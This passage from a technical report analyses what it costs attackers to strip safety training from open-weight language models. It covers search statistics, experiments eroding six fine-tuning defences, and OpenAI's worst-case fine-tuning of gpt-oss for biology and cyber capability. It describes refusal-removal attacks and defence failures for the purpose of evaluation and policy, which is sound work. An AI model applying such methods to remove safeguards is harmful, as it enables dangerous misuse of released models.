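The third way to account for search is to show how the result improves with the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Show Your Work* for ordinary machine-learning research, where a method can look better because its developers tuned it for longer. In one example, they gave two text classifiers 50 random trials each. The simpler classifier had the higher expected accuracy up to 10 trials, and the neural network was better after that. The ranking of two defences could also depend on how many trials the attacker runs.

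Suppose an evaluator has run B trials with randomly chosen settings. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored strictly less. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, all of them score v or less with probability F(v)^n. The best attempt is therefore exactly v with probability F(v)^n − F⁻(v)^n, and the expected best result is

E(n) = Σ v × [F(v)^n − F⁻(v)^n],

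summed over the different scores v.

In an invented set of 40 trials, 24 score 0.2, 12 score 0.5 and 4 score 0.8. The untampered model scores 0.2, and trials that broke the utility constraint also count as 0.2, because an attacker would discard those results and keep the original model. The probability that the best of n attempts scores 0.2 is 0.6^n. For 0.5 it is 0.9^n − 0.6^n, and for 0.8 it is 1 − 0.9^n.

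| Attempts | Chance of reaching 0.8 | Expected best score | Cost at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 | $0.10 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.60 | $0.50 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.69 | $1.00 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.80 | $4.00 |

TamperBench's method would give 0.8 for this model. That is the right figure for H(c), the worst case, because the successful settings exist and someone may find them. But an attacker who spends a dollar on random trials should expect about 0.69. If only one of the 40 trials had reached 0.8, the method would still give 0.8, although a new set of 40 random trials would reach it only 64 per cent of the time.

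The same data can be used to estimate how much compute an attacker needs on average to succeed. If a share p of the trials reaches the attacker's target and each trial uses c compute on average, an attacker who stops at the first success uses an average of c/p. In the example, reaching 0.8 takes ten trials on average and reaching 0.5 takes two and a half. A defence that halves p therefore doubles the expected compute, even if the successful run is no longer than before. Much of TAR's protection against Qi and colleagues' attacks seems to have come from lowering p, since the outcome depended heavily on the seed and the training code.

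Dodge and colleagues make no claim about results beyond the B trials actually run, so 40 trials cannot show what an attacker would find in 400. A follow-up analysis, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), defines the target as the expected maximum of n independent draws. The formula tends to underestimate this slightly because it in effect allows the same trial to come up twice. Averaging over all sets of five different trials in the example gives 0.61 instead of 0.60.

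A bigger obstacle for TamperBench is that the formula assumes independent attempts, and Optuna's are not. Its later trials concentrate on settings that did well earlier, so shuffling the trials would make an attacker with five attempts look better informed than they would be. An evaluator could use random search instead, or repeat the whole Optuna search several times and average the best score after each number of trials. Random search is easier to report on, but it may understate what a competent attacker can do with the same compute.

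### Who pays for the search

An attacker who copies a published recipe spends compute only on the run that succeeds. Over time this is the more important case, because a recipe that works once will continue to work on every released copy. If the attacker who developed the recipe also uploads the tampered model, everyone else can download it without doing any training.

The first attacker on a new model doesn't know which attack and settings will work, so they pay for failed trials too. Counting all 40 trials gives only a rough estimate of their cost, because they might succeed on the third trial and stop, or might pick the wrong kind of attack and need to try several. Searching all eight fine-tuning attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $31 estimated from FLOPs, or $110 estimated from running times. Counting the 40 trials also leaves out earlier research, since Hossain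 and colleagues based their ranges of settings on published attacks.

Most real attackers probably fall between these cases. They would start from settings that worked on a similar model and adjust them, which should take more than one trial but fewer than 40. The number depends on how well settings transfer between models. An evaluator could measure this by applying one model's best settings unchanged to a second model, then comparing the second model's harmfulness with what a full search on it produces.

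The cost of the winning run should therefore count for more than the cost of the search when deciding whether to release weights. The search cost indicates how long the safeguard might hold before someone publishes a way round it. Relying on that delay would be unwise when 40 trials cost less than a restaurant meal, but it might be reasonable for a model on which each trial costs thousands of dollars.

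### Forty trials on a larger model

TamperBench fixes the number of trials, examples and possible steps for all 21 models, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With the same assumptions as before, and full fine-tuning throughout:

| Parameters | FLOPs for 40 trials | Cost of 40 trials | Trials affordable with 2.0 × 10^18 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^17 | $0.29 | 533 |
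| 8 billion | 2.0 × 10^18 | $3.90 | 40 |
| 32 billion | 8.2 × 10^18 | $16 | 10 |
| 70 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 | $34 | 4 |

The protocol gives the attacker of an 8-billion-parameter model 13 times as much compute as the attacker of Qwen3-0.6B, and it would give the attacker of a 70-billion-parameter model nearly 9 times as much as the attacker of the 8-billion-parameter model. If the evaluator fixed the FLOPs instead, the attacker of the largest model could run only four complete trials. In the invented example, cutting attempts from 40 to 4 lowers the expected best score from 0.80 to 0.56. A larger model could therefore look more resistant under a fixed compute budget even if its safeguards were no better.

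When Hossain and colleagues extended the protocol to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, they reduced it to 30 trials and 64 training examples. Running 30 trials instead of 40 saves a quarter of the compute. Using fewer examples saves compute only if the runs are also shorter, since the attacker can repeat the examples. It probably also weakens the attack. In a separate test with 70 trials on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best LoRA attacks scored about 0.63 with 64 examples and about 0.7 with 3,000, at similar levels of capability. Scores for the larger models are therefore not directly comparable with those for the 21 smaller ones, because a lower score could simply mean a weaker attack.

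## Six defences attacked for longer: 72 cost curves

TamperBench's search changed the learning rate, the prompt format and the number of steps together, so its results don't show what longer training does by itself. Zloczower and colleagues kept the data, the training objective and the schedule fixed and measured the model as the attack continued. They argue that a developer can't counter longer attacks by training the defence for longer, because the developer must commit to the released weights before the attacker chooses how long to attack.

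Most earlier tests stopped sooner. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, studies of harmful fine-tuning typically ran at most 250 steps when training the whole model and 2,000 to 2,500 with LoRA.

### Two strategies and four templates

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by what their developers meant them to do to an attack. Anchoring defences are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from working, while self-destruction defences let it work but are meant to make it ruin the model's general capability. Results can differ from these intentions. TAR counts as anchoring, although attacks on it often ended with a ruined model.

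The survey also groups the defences by the loss the defender minimises. In the table, θ is the model's weights. L_align is the ordinary loss for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, L_c is the part of L_align for harmless requests, and L_h is the loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model readily produces them.

| Template | Loss the defender minimises | Methods in the experiment |
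|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max L_align(θ + δ) over small changes δ, plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | None |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SDD |

A robust basin is a region around the released weights in which the model keeps refusing. To widen this region, Vaccine perturbs the model's activations during training, while VAA and SAM-unlearning perturb the weights. Information removal, as in Representation Noising, uses a penalty, R_purge, to scramble the activations on harmful text.

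Look-ahead methods simulate an attack and penalise an outcome the defender doesn't want, measured by R. TAR simulates 64 steps, while Booster and CTRAP simulate one. Booster uses that step for anchoring, whereas CTRAP uses it for self-destruction, training the attacked model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. The coupling term L_couple ties harmful learning to a loss of capability without simulating an attack. SDD, for example, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Training this habit away is supposed to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

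Zloczower and colleagues conclude that each of these losses contains a finite model of the attacker, which covers weight changes up to a certain size, the AI model's activations when the developer trained it, a short simulated attack, or a learned link between harmful and harmless behaviour. Nothing enforces the protection after release, so they predict that enough further training will move the weights outside the region the defence covers.

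### The experiment

The six defences were applied to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model from Hugging Face. SAM-unlearning was originally designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and was adapted here to target harmful answers in general.

The attack uses LoRA to fine-tune each model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. It makes three passes through the data (epochs) in batches of 8, for a total of 3,375 steps. Zloczower and colleagues ran the attack at peak learning rates of 10^-5, 3 × 10^-5 and 10^-4, with 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the original chat models. They did not search for better settings, which TamperBench does.

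Each run has 21 checkpoints, close together at the start and further apart later. At each checkpoint, StrongREJECT scored the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, with 600 questions in total.

### How to read a cost curve

Each of these cost curves plots harmfulness against the amount of training, with capability and the undefended model shown for comparison.

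The delay is the horizontal distance between the defended and undefended curves at a given level of harmfulness. If the undefended model reaches 0.4 after 1 million tokens of training and the defended one after 3 million, the defence has delayed the attacker by a factor of three, or 2 million tokens. That much extra LoRA training on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about 12 cents. Because the axis is logarithmic, a delay that looks wide may still be cheap. Later checkpoints in this experiment are a factor of about 1.5 apart, so delays smaller than that are hard to measure.

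The vertical distance at the end of the run is the final gap. If it is still shrinking when the run stops, the defence may only be slowing the attack. A gap that stays the same while training grows tenfold is much better evidence of protection. Testing for this is equivalent to repeating the doubling check from the first section several times.

Harmfulness and capability have to be measured at the same checkpoint. If the final model has lost too much capability, the attacker can use an earlier checkpoint. The relevant figure is then the highest harmfulness reached before the capability loss became unacceptable, which may be well below the curve's peak.

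### What happened in the 72 runs

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the last checkpoint than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. An increase of 0.022 is too small to count as a success for the attacker, so the rise in every run does not show that every defence failed.

The results are clearest for Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, six quite different defences made almost no difference to how harmful the model became. The undefended model ended at 0.528 and the defended ones between 0.515 and 0.527.

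This attack may not be able to score above about 0.53, since it trains the models to write answers like those in BeaverTails. TamperBench found attacks that scored above 0.74, though on different test requests. The defences didn't lower the score that this attack reached, but a stronger attack might still reveal differences between them.

In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of tokens as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay an attack. They give no average delay, but the matching range suggests that it was usually short.

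Four runs at the highest learning rate show how differently capability can behave:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

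The attack on Vaccine fully succeeded, because the model became more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, capability fell by 13 per cent of its starting value. If TamperBench's 10 per cent limit applied to this measure, the final model would not count as a successful attack, although an earlier checkpoint might. VAA on Qwen3 ended at about the accuracy of random guessing, so its final harmfulness of 0.241 is of little use to anyone.

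The results also depend on the reference model. Zloczower and colleagues compare each defended model with the original chat model, but building the defences involves extra refusal training, which alone might help a little. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a model with ordinary refusal training as the reference. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary refusal training complied with 56 per cent of the harmful requests in one test set. The figure was 57 per cent with Booster and 73 per cent with Vaccine. These numbers come from the developers of a rival defence, who had no reason to tune the other methods to perform well.

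### Does the account explain the exception?

VAA, short for Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 at every checkpoint and all three learning rates. Nothing in its design suggests that it should last longer than the others. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, first simulate a harmful fine-tuning run and note which refusals the model forgets. They then train on the forgotten and the remembered refusals as separate groups, and sample more often from the group on which the model is doing worse. For group i, the loss is

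(1 − λ)ℓ_i(θ) + λℓ_i(θ + ε_i),

where ε_i is one step of fixed length in the direction that most increases that group's loss, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. This is a robust basin with a small radius.

In the original test of VAA, the attacker fine-tuned the model for five epochs on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The share of harmful answers rose from 14.6 per cent after one epoch to 20.0 per cent after five, while with ordinary refusal training it rose from 27.7 to 32.9 per cent. So VAA was eroding by the time the model had processed 500 harmful examples, counting repeats. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, the model processes 27,000. That attack eroded VAA on Llama-3.1, as the account predicts, but hardly at all on Zephyr.

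Damage to the model is one possible explanation. Before any attack, VAA had lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425. Random guessing would score about 0.25 on three of the four tests and more on TruthfulQA, where several options can be correct, so VAA had removed over half of the model's lead over guessing. A model that writes badly gets low scores from a judge that looks for useful answers, and critics made the same point about TAR. But the Vaccine model based on Llama-2 started at 0.451 and still became harmful, so an attack can work on a model that scores low on these tests. The VAA model's written answers to harmless requests would be better evidence.

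The account is hard to refute with an experiment like this. It predicts that protection ends with enough training, so if a defence survives 3,375 steps, anyone can say the attack was too short. Zloczower and colleagues admit they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

A sharper prediction is that a defence trained against a longer simulated attack should also last longer. This held for TAR with simulated attacks of 8 to 64 steps. PATCHER, the rival defence, simulates attacks of up to several hundred steps. It records the total change an attack makes to the weights, then trains the model to keep refusing when that change is added to its weights. It reuses each recorded change for 1,000 training steps, so the standard version needs only 15 simulated attacks of 300 steps, or 4,500 simulated steps in total, compared with TAR's 48,000.

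With a simulated attack of 50 steps, PATCHER gave little protection against the 2,000-step test attack. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew to 300 steps, where compliance with harmful requests was 18 per cent, and the gains then diminished. This supports the account, but the test attack did not contain many more harmful examples than the simulated one, and that number probably matters most. Only a fifth of the test data was harmful, so 2,000 steps in batches of 4 contained 1,600 harmful examples, compared with 1,200 in the 300-step simulated attack. The simulated attack was limited in its data as well as its length. When the attacker used a different harmful dataset, compliance was 71 per cent with PATCHER and 76 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

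PATCHER's developers also derive a bound on how far the gradient used in training can differ from the gradient that would make the model safest after the real attack. Relative to the size of the latter, the error σ satisfies

σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

Here η is the learning rate, and T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and G limits the ratio between the gradients' sizes. A longer simulated attack reduces the term that contains T_train, but the term M₋T_test grows with the length of the real attack, even if the defender guessed that length exactly. The result holds only when the learning rate is small and both attacks use the same data. Although a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error grows, it suggests why simulating more steps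 might bring diminishing returns.

### What the early and late checkpoints leave out

The attack uses a single learning-rate schedule for the whole run, in which the rate rises from zero for 337 steps and then falls along a cosine curve until step 3,375. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints fall within the rise. The first checkpoint is the unchanged model, because the first step has a learning rate of zero.

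The sum of the learning rates used so far roughly measures how far the attack has pushed the weights. By step 104, that sum equals only 16 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who planned a 100-step run would raise the learning rate faster and would probably get much further, provided the defended model didn't become unstable as TAR did. The early part of a curve therefore overstates how much training a short attack needs, and an evaluator who wants that figure has to run short attacks with schedules designed for their length.

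The end of the curve needs similar caution. If the cosine schedule falls to zero, as is usual, the learning rate is down to 28 per cent of its peak by step 2,292. The remaining 1,083 steps are almost a third of the run but contribute only 6 per cent of the summed learning rate. Harmfulness may level off there because the learning rate is too low to change the model much.

After step 1,125, the attacker repeats the same 9,000 examples in the same order. The experiment therefore tests longer training, not more data, and the two could have different effects. PATCHER's protection, for instance, weakened as the number of distinct examples grew.

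Each curve comes from a single random seed. Qi and colleagues found that changing the seed could decide whether an attack on TAR succeeded, so any one curve is much less reliable than the pattern across all 72. For VAA on Zephyr, runs at three learning rates agree, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one lucky attack run. But all three runs start from the same defended model, and a second VAA model trained with another seed might behave differently.

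Zloczower and colleagues also used one dataset and one training objective, and chose the settings of four of the defences using the capability questions. With so few questions, the standard error of a capability score is about 0.02, so the drop from 0.425 to 0.378 for VAA on Zephyr could be partly noise.

### The longest run in FLOPs

The token counts on the horizontal axis exclude the prompts, and the same data gives different counts for models that split text into tokens differently. Zloczower and colleagues warn against reading the axis as an estimate of total compute.

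The length limit gives a safer figure. Each example has at most 512 tokens, so three passes through 9,000 examples come to at most 13.8 million tokens. With LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, that is

4 × 8 billion × 13.8 million ≈ 4.4 × 10^17 FLOPs.

At the speed and price assumed in the first section, the run takes 18 minutes on one H100 and costs 84 cents. If the examples average 200 tokens, it costs 33 cents.

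The longest attack uses at most 0.00006 per cent of the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs estimated earlier for pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. An attacker limited to one per cent of pretraining compute could still use 16,000 times as much as the longest attack.

Measured in compute, the attack isn't long compared with the other experiments. A typical 500-step attack by TAR's red team took about the same amount, 4.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, because it used full fine-tuning and batches of 64. The 300-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* took at least 27 times as much. Zloczower and colleagues show that resistance usually disappears for less than a dollar. Their experiment provides very little evidence about what an attacker with $100 could do to the one defence that held.

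If the developer has also released the base model (the version from before chat and refusal training), a defence can in practice raise the compute an attacker needs only to a limit well below that of pretraining, because beyond that limit the attacker could start from the base model instead. *Token Buncher* estimates that turning a base model into a comparably harmful assistant takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. Even the lower figure is over 1,600 times the longest run here, though the processors may differ.

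## gpt-oss: a developer plays the well-funded attacker before release

Nearly all the attacks described so far cost less than $100. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on compute. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, which doesn't measure what the model could do after an attacker modifies it.

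### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. The attacker also has a high compute budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours", but lacks the expertise and compute to train a comparable model from scratch.

The budget is the attacker's, not the amount OpenAI spent on the tests. Seven figures could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions only "a large budget of compute". Wallace and colleagues give no number of steps, tokens or FLOPs in their description of the training. They describe the horizontal axis of one training curve only as linear in the number of steps.

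The upper part of the dollar range is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. That much compute costs $5.8 million at the $2.74 an hour used in earlier sections, or $3.6 million at the contract price of October 2025. An attacker near the top of the range could therefore pay for the compute for the whole training run. The assumptions are consistent if the budget is near $1 million, or if the attacker lacks the expertise to train a model from scratch.

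Even $1 million is a very large budget compared with those in other evaluations. It buys 365,000 GPU-hours, or 17 per cent of the number OpenAI used to train the model.

### What OpenAI trained and measured

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model on specialist tasks with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model in a coding environment on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.

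The main reference was o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a model that scored no better than o3 would probably be below it too. Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology results with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

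| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
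| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the four outside tests. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, it judged the fine-tuned model to be below o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training.

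Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. On long-answer questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. As earlier sections showed, an attacker can remove refusals cheaply, so part of this increase doesn't depend on a million-dollar budget. The fine-tuned model stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at this skill.

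In cybersecurity, the training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals could not help. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses on long tasks, which OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on extensively.

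Wallace and colleagues also tested whether data filtering had made a difference. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After both had learned not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But the result is weak evidence against the much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a subject from half the data.

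### How dangerous, rather than how expensive

Wallace and colleagues fix a large compute budget and measure how dangerous the model can become within it, rather than how much compute recovery takes. In the notation of the first section, they estimate something like H(c) at a single large value of c, with dangerous capability in place of harmful answers.

The two measures support different claims. OpenAI didn't claim that gpt-oss's refusal training would hold, and in its own test it removed the refusals almost completely. It argued that the model would still be below High without them, and that other open-weight models already offered nearly as much help in biology. If both points are correct, it matters little whether removing the safeguard costs $1 or $1,000. The cost would have mattered a great deal if the fine-tuned model had reached High.

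An evaluator who found the true maximum for an attacker with $1 million wouldn't need to repeat the test at lower budgets, because that attacker can do anything that one with $1,000 can do. But as in the earlier experiments, the result is only a lower bound on that maximum, so a weak attack would make the model look safer to release than it is.

The missing budget figure matters most if capability was still rising when training ended. A reader would then need to know whether OpenAI had spent $10,000 or $5 million, because only the larger sum would be good evidence of what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could achieve. If capability had stopped rising well before the end, doubling the compute would probably have changed little.

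Several less compute-intensive ways to improve the model's performance had little effect. In biology, taking the most common answer from several attempts did not raise the scores. In cybersecurity, imitating a stronger model's successful solutions or having the model choose among several possible next actions added at most four percentage points. These results make it less likely that OpenAI missed an easy improvement, though the same team tried all the methods with the same tools.

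### Counting compute in reinforcement learning

For ordinary fine-tuning, the training tokens and the 6N formula are enough to estimate the FLOPs. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text that it learns from. It makes several attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. With N active parameters, the total is about

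2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens used for training.

If the attacker trains once on everything the model generates, the total is 8N per token, and the 6N formula leaves out a quarter of the compute. It leaves out more if the attacker discards some attempts. For example, with many algorithms, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score, but generating those attempts still took compute.

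Since OpenAI hasn't published the size of its runs, the following example uses invented settings. The attacker trains gpt-oss-120b for 500 steps. Each step has 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt averages 20,000 tokens, including any web pages the model reads. This length is plausible, since OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model uses over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a mathematics competition. The run has

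500 × 128 × 16 × 20,000 = 20.5 billion tokens.

The model has 117 billion parameters, but only 5.13 billion are active for any one token, so N is 5.13 billion. Using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of 23.

The dollar figure also depends on how fast the processor runs when the model generates text. Earlier sections assumed 40 per cent of peak speed for training, when the processor can work on many tokens at once. Generation is less efficient because the model produces each attempt one token at a time, and the processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The example assumes 5 per cent of peak speed for generation, but the true figure varies widely with the software and the number of attempts that run in parallel.

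| | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the attempts | 2.1 × 10^20 | 1,170 | $3,200 |
| Training on them | 6.3 × 10^20 | 440 | $1,200 |
| Total | 8.4 × 10^20 | 1,610 | $4,400 |

Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs but nearly three quarters of the cost. Someone who applied the 40 per cent figure to the whole run would estimate $1,600. A FLOP budget alone is therefore a poor guide to the price of reinforcement learning, and evaluators should also report GPU-hours.

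If the attacker trained on only a quarter of the attempts, the total would fall to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the 6N formula would leave out more than half of it. The example also omits part of the compute for attention, which adds almost 30 per cent over 20,000 tokens by the correction in the first section, even though half of this model's layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. It also omits the compute for a model that scores the attempts, the time processors spend waiting for web pages or commands, and all failed runs.

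An attacker with $1 million could afford more than 220 runs of this size. OpenAI may have done much larger runs than the example, or it may have spent far less than its assumed attacker could. Its published figures don't show which.

An attacker can also use compute after training by letting the model attempt a task repeatedly, and a limit on fine-tuning compute would not cover those attempts. Wallace and colleagues extend a curve fitted to their results and estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. At 20,000 tokens per attempt and the same generation speed, 367 attempts cost a little over $1. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses offline, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live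 system.

### What outsiders could check

Before publication, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and training, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data and a new test for finding errors in protocols, but declined to use more elaborate methods of choosing among attempts in all the evaluations.

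In adopting a recommendation about the budget, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about the compute, skill and data of attackers with few resources, but left cost estimates for later work. The reviewers could therefore judge whether the method was sensible, but readers still can't tell how much compute it used.

Wallace and colleagues share only an outline of the method to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold training data and settings, but a weaker reason to withhold the total number of GPU-hours, which would help an attacker very little and would let others judge how thorough the test was.

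Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the attack exactly, because the company has kept the fine-tuned models, some of the data and its training software private. But anyone can download gpt-oss and try a different attack. If an outsider made the model much more dangerous with less than $1 million of compute, that would refute OpenAI's worst-case estimate. A failed attempt would give the estimate some support if the outsider reported the budget.

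### Comparisons that age

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned, most of which had no browser. The comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to those models, than it is. This makes the comparison a conservative test of the claim that gpt-oss adds little to existing risks.

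The result also depended on when the models were compared. SecureBio had found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open-weight baseline at the time. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. Their arrival strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

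Open-weight models have improved a good deal since then. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but outperforms some in certain categories. An attacker would now probably start from a newer model than gpt-oss, so the risk gpt-oss adds to what is already available has probably fallen.

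Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in this reasoning. Each developer can show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, but a series of such releases can still reach High. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The estimate of absolute risk also becomes outdated, because better methods let an attacker get more from the same compute. Wallace and colleagues say they might have underestimated the worst case because their datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't put the filtered biology documents back into the training data. An attacker today could generate training data with stronger models than OpenAI had in 2025, and could give gpt-oss better software for long tasks. The better software might matter more in cybersecurity, where many failures came from poor time management and tool use.

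Removing refusals has also become easier. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes how Financial Times journalists did it to a Llama model in under ten minutes with a free tool and ordinary hardware. A person without the skills OpenAI assumed can therefore carry out the first stage of its attack, although this stage doesn't give the model any new capabilities.

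OpenAI's conclusion therefore applies to the methods of August 2025. A developer can repeat the test with better methods, but it can't withdraw the weights if the new result is worse.

### Reporting since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Only the gpt-oss documentation mentioned tampering tests. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and the survey doesn't cover releases in 2026.

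In 2026, Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and published an account of how it assessed Inkling. The summary of Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) mentions robust safety testing and staged releases but no attacker budget.

Developers' general safety policies are also vague about what attackers can spend. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. Many use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Only the policy from Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, gives an amount of money. It describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute to attack critical infrastructure. Magic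 wants to guard against this threat, but the figure is not the budget of a test it has run.

Most of these companies keep their best models closed. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax mostly haven't published such descriptions, even though they can't control their models after release. Such descriptions could include figures. Zhang cites a scale by the research organisation RAND for attackers who try to steal model weights, on which one level is a skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

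Another Chinese open-weight developer has since moved towards testing. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, rather than by how it behaves as released.

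They describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In describing the release, they mention neither adversarial fine-tuning nor an attacker budget.

The framework divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, but doesn't specify how much compute or money each group has. Skilled developers have one machine and publicly available tools. The $4,400 run in the example above would take a little over eight days on a machine with eight H100s, so a skilled developer could have enough compute for it. They would probably find it harder to get specialist data and reliable software for reinforcement learning.

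## Two legal rules that count fine-tuning compute

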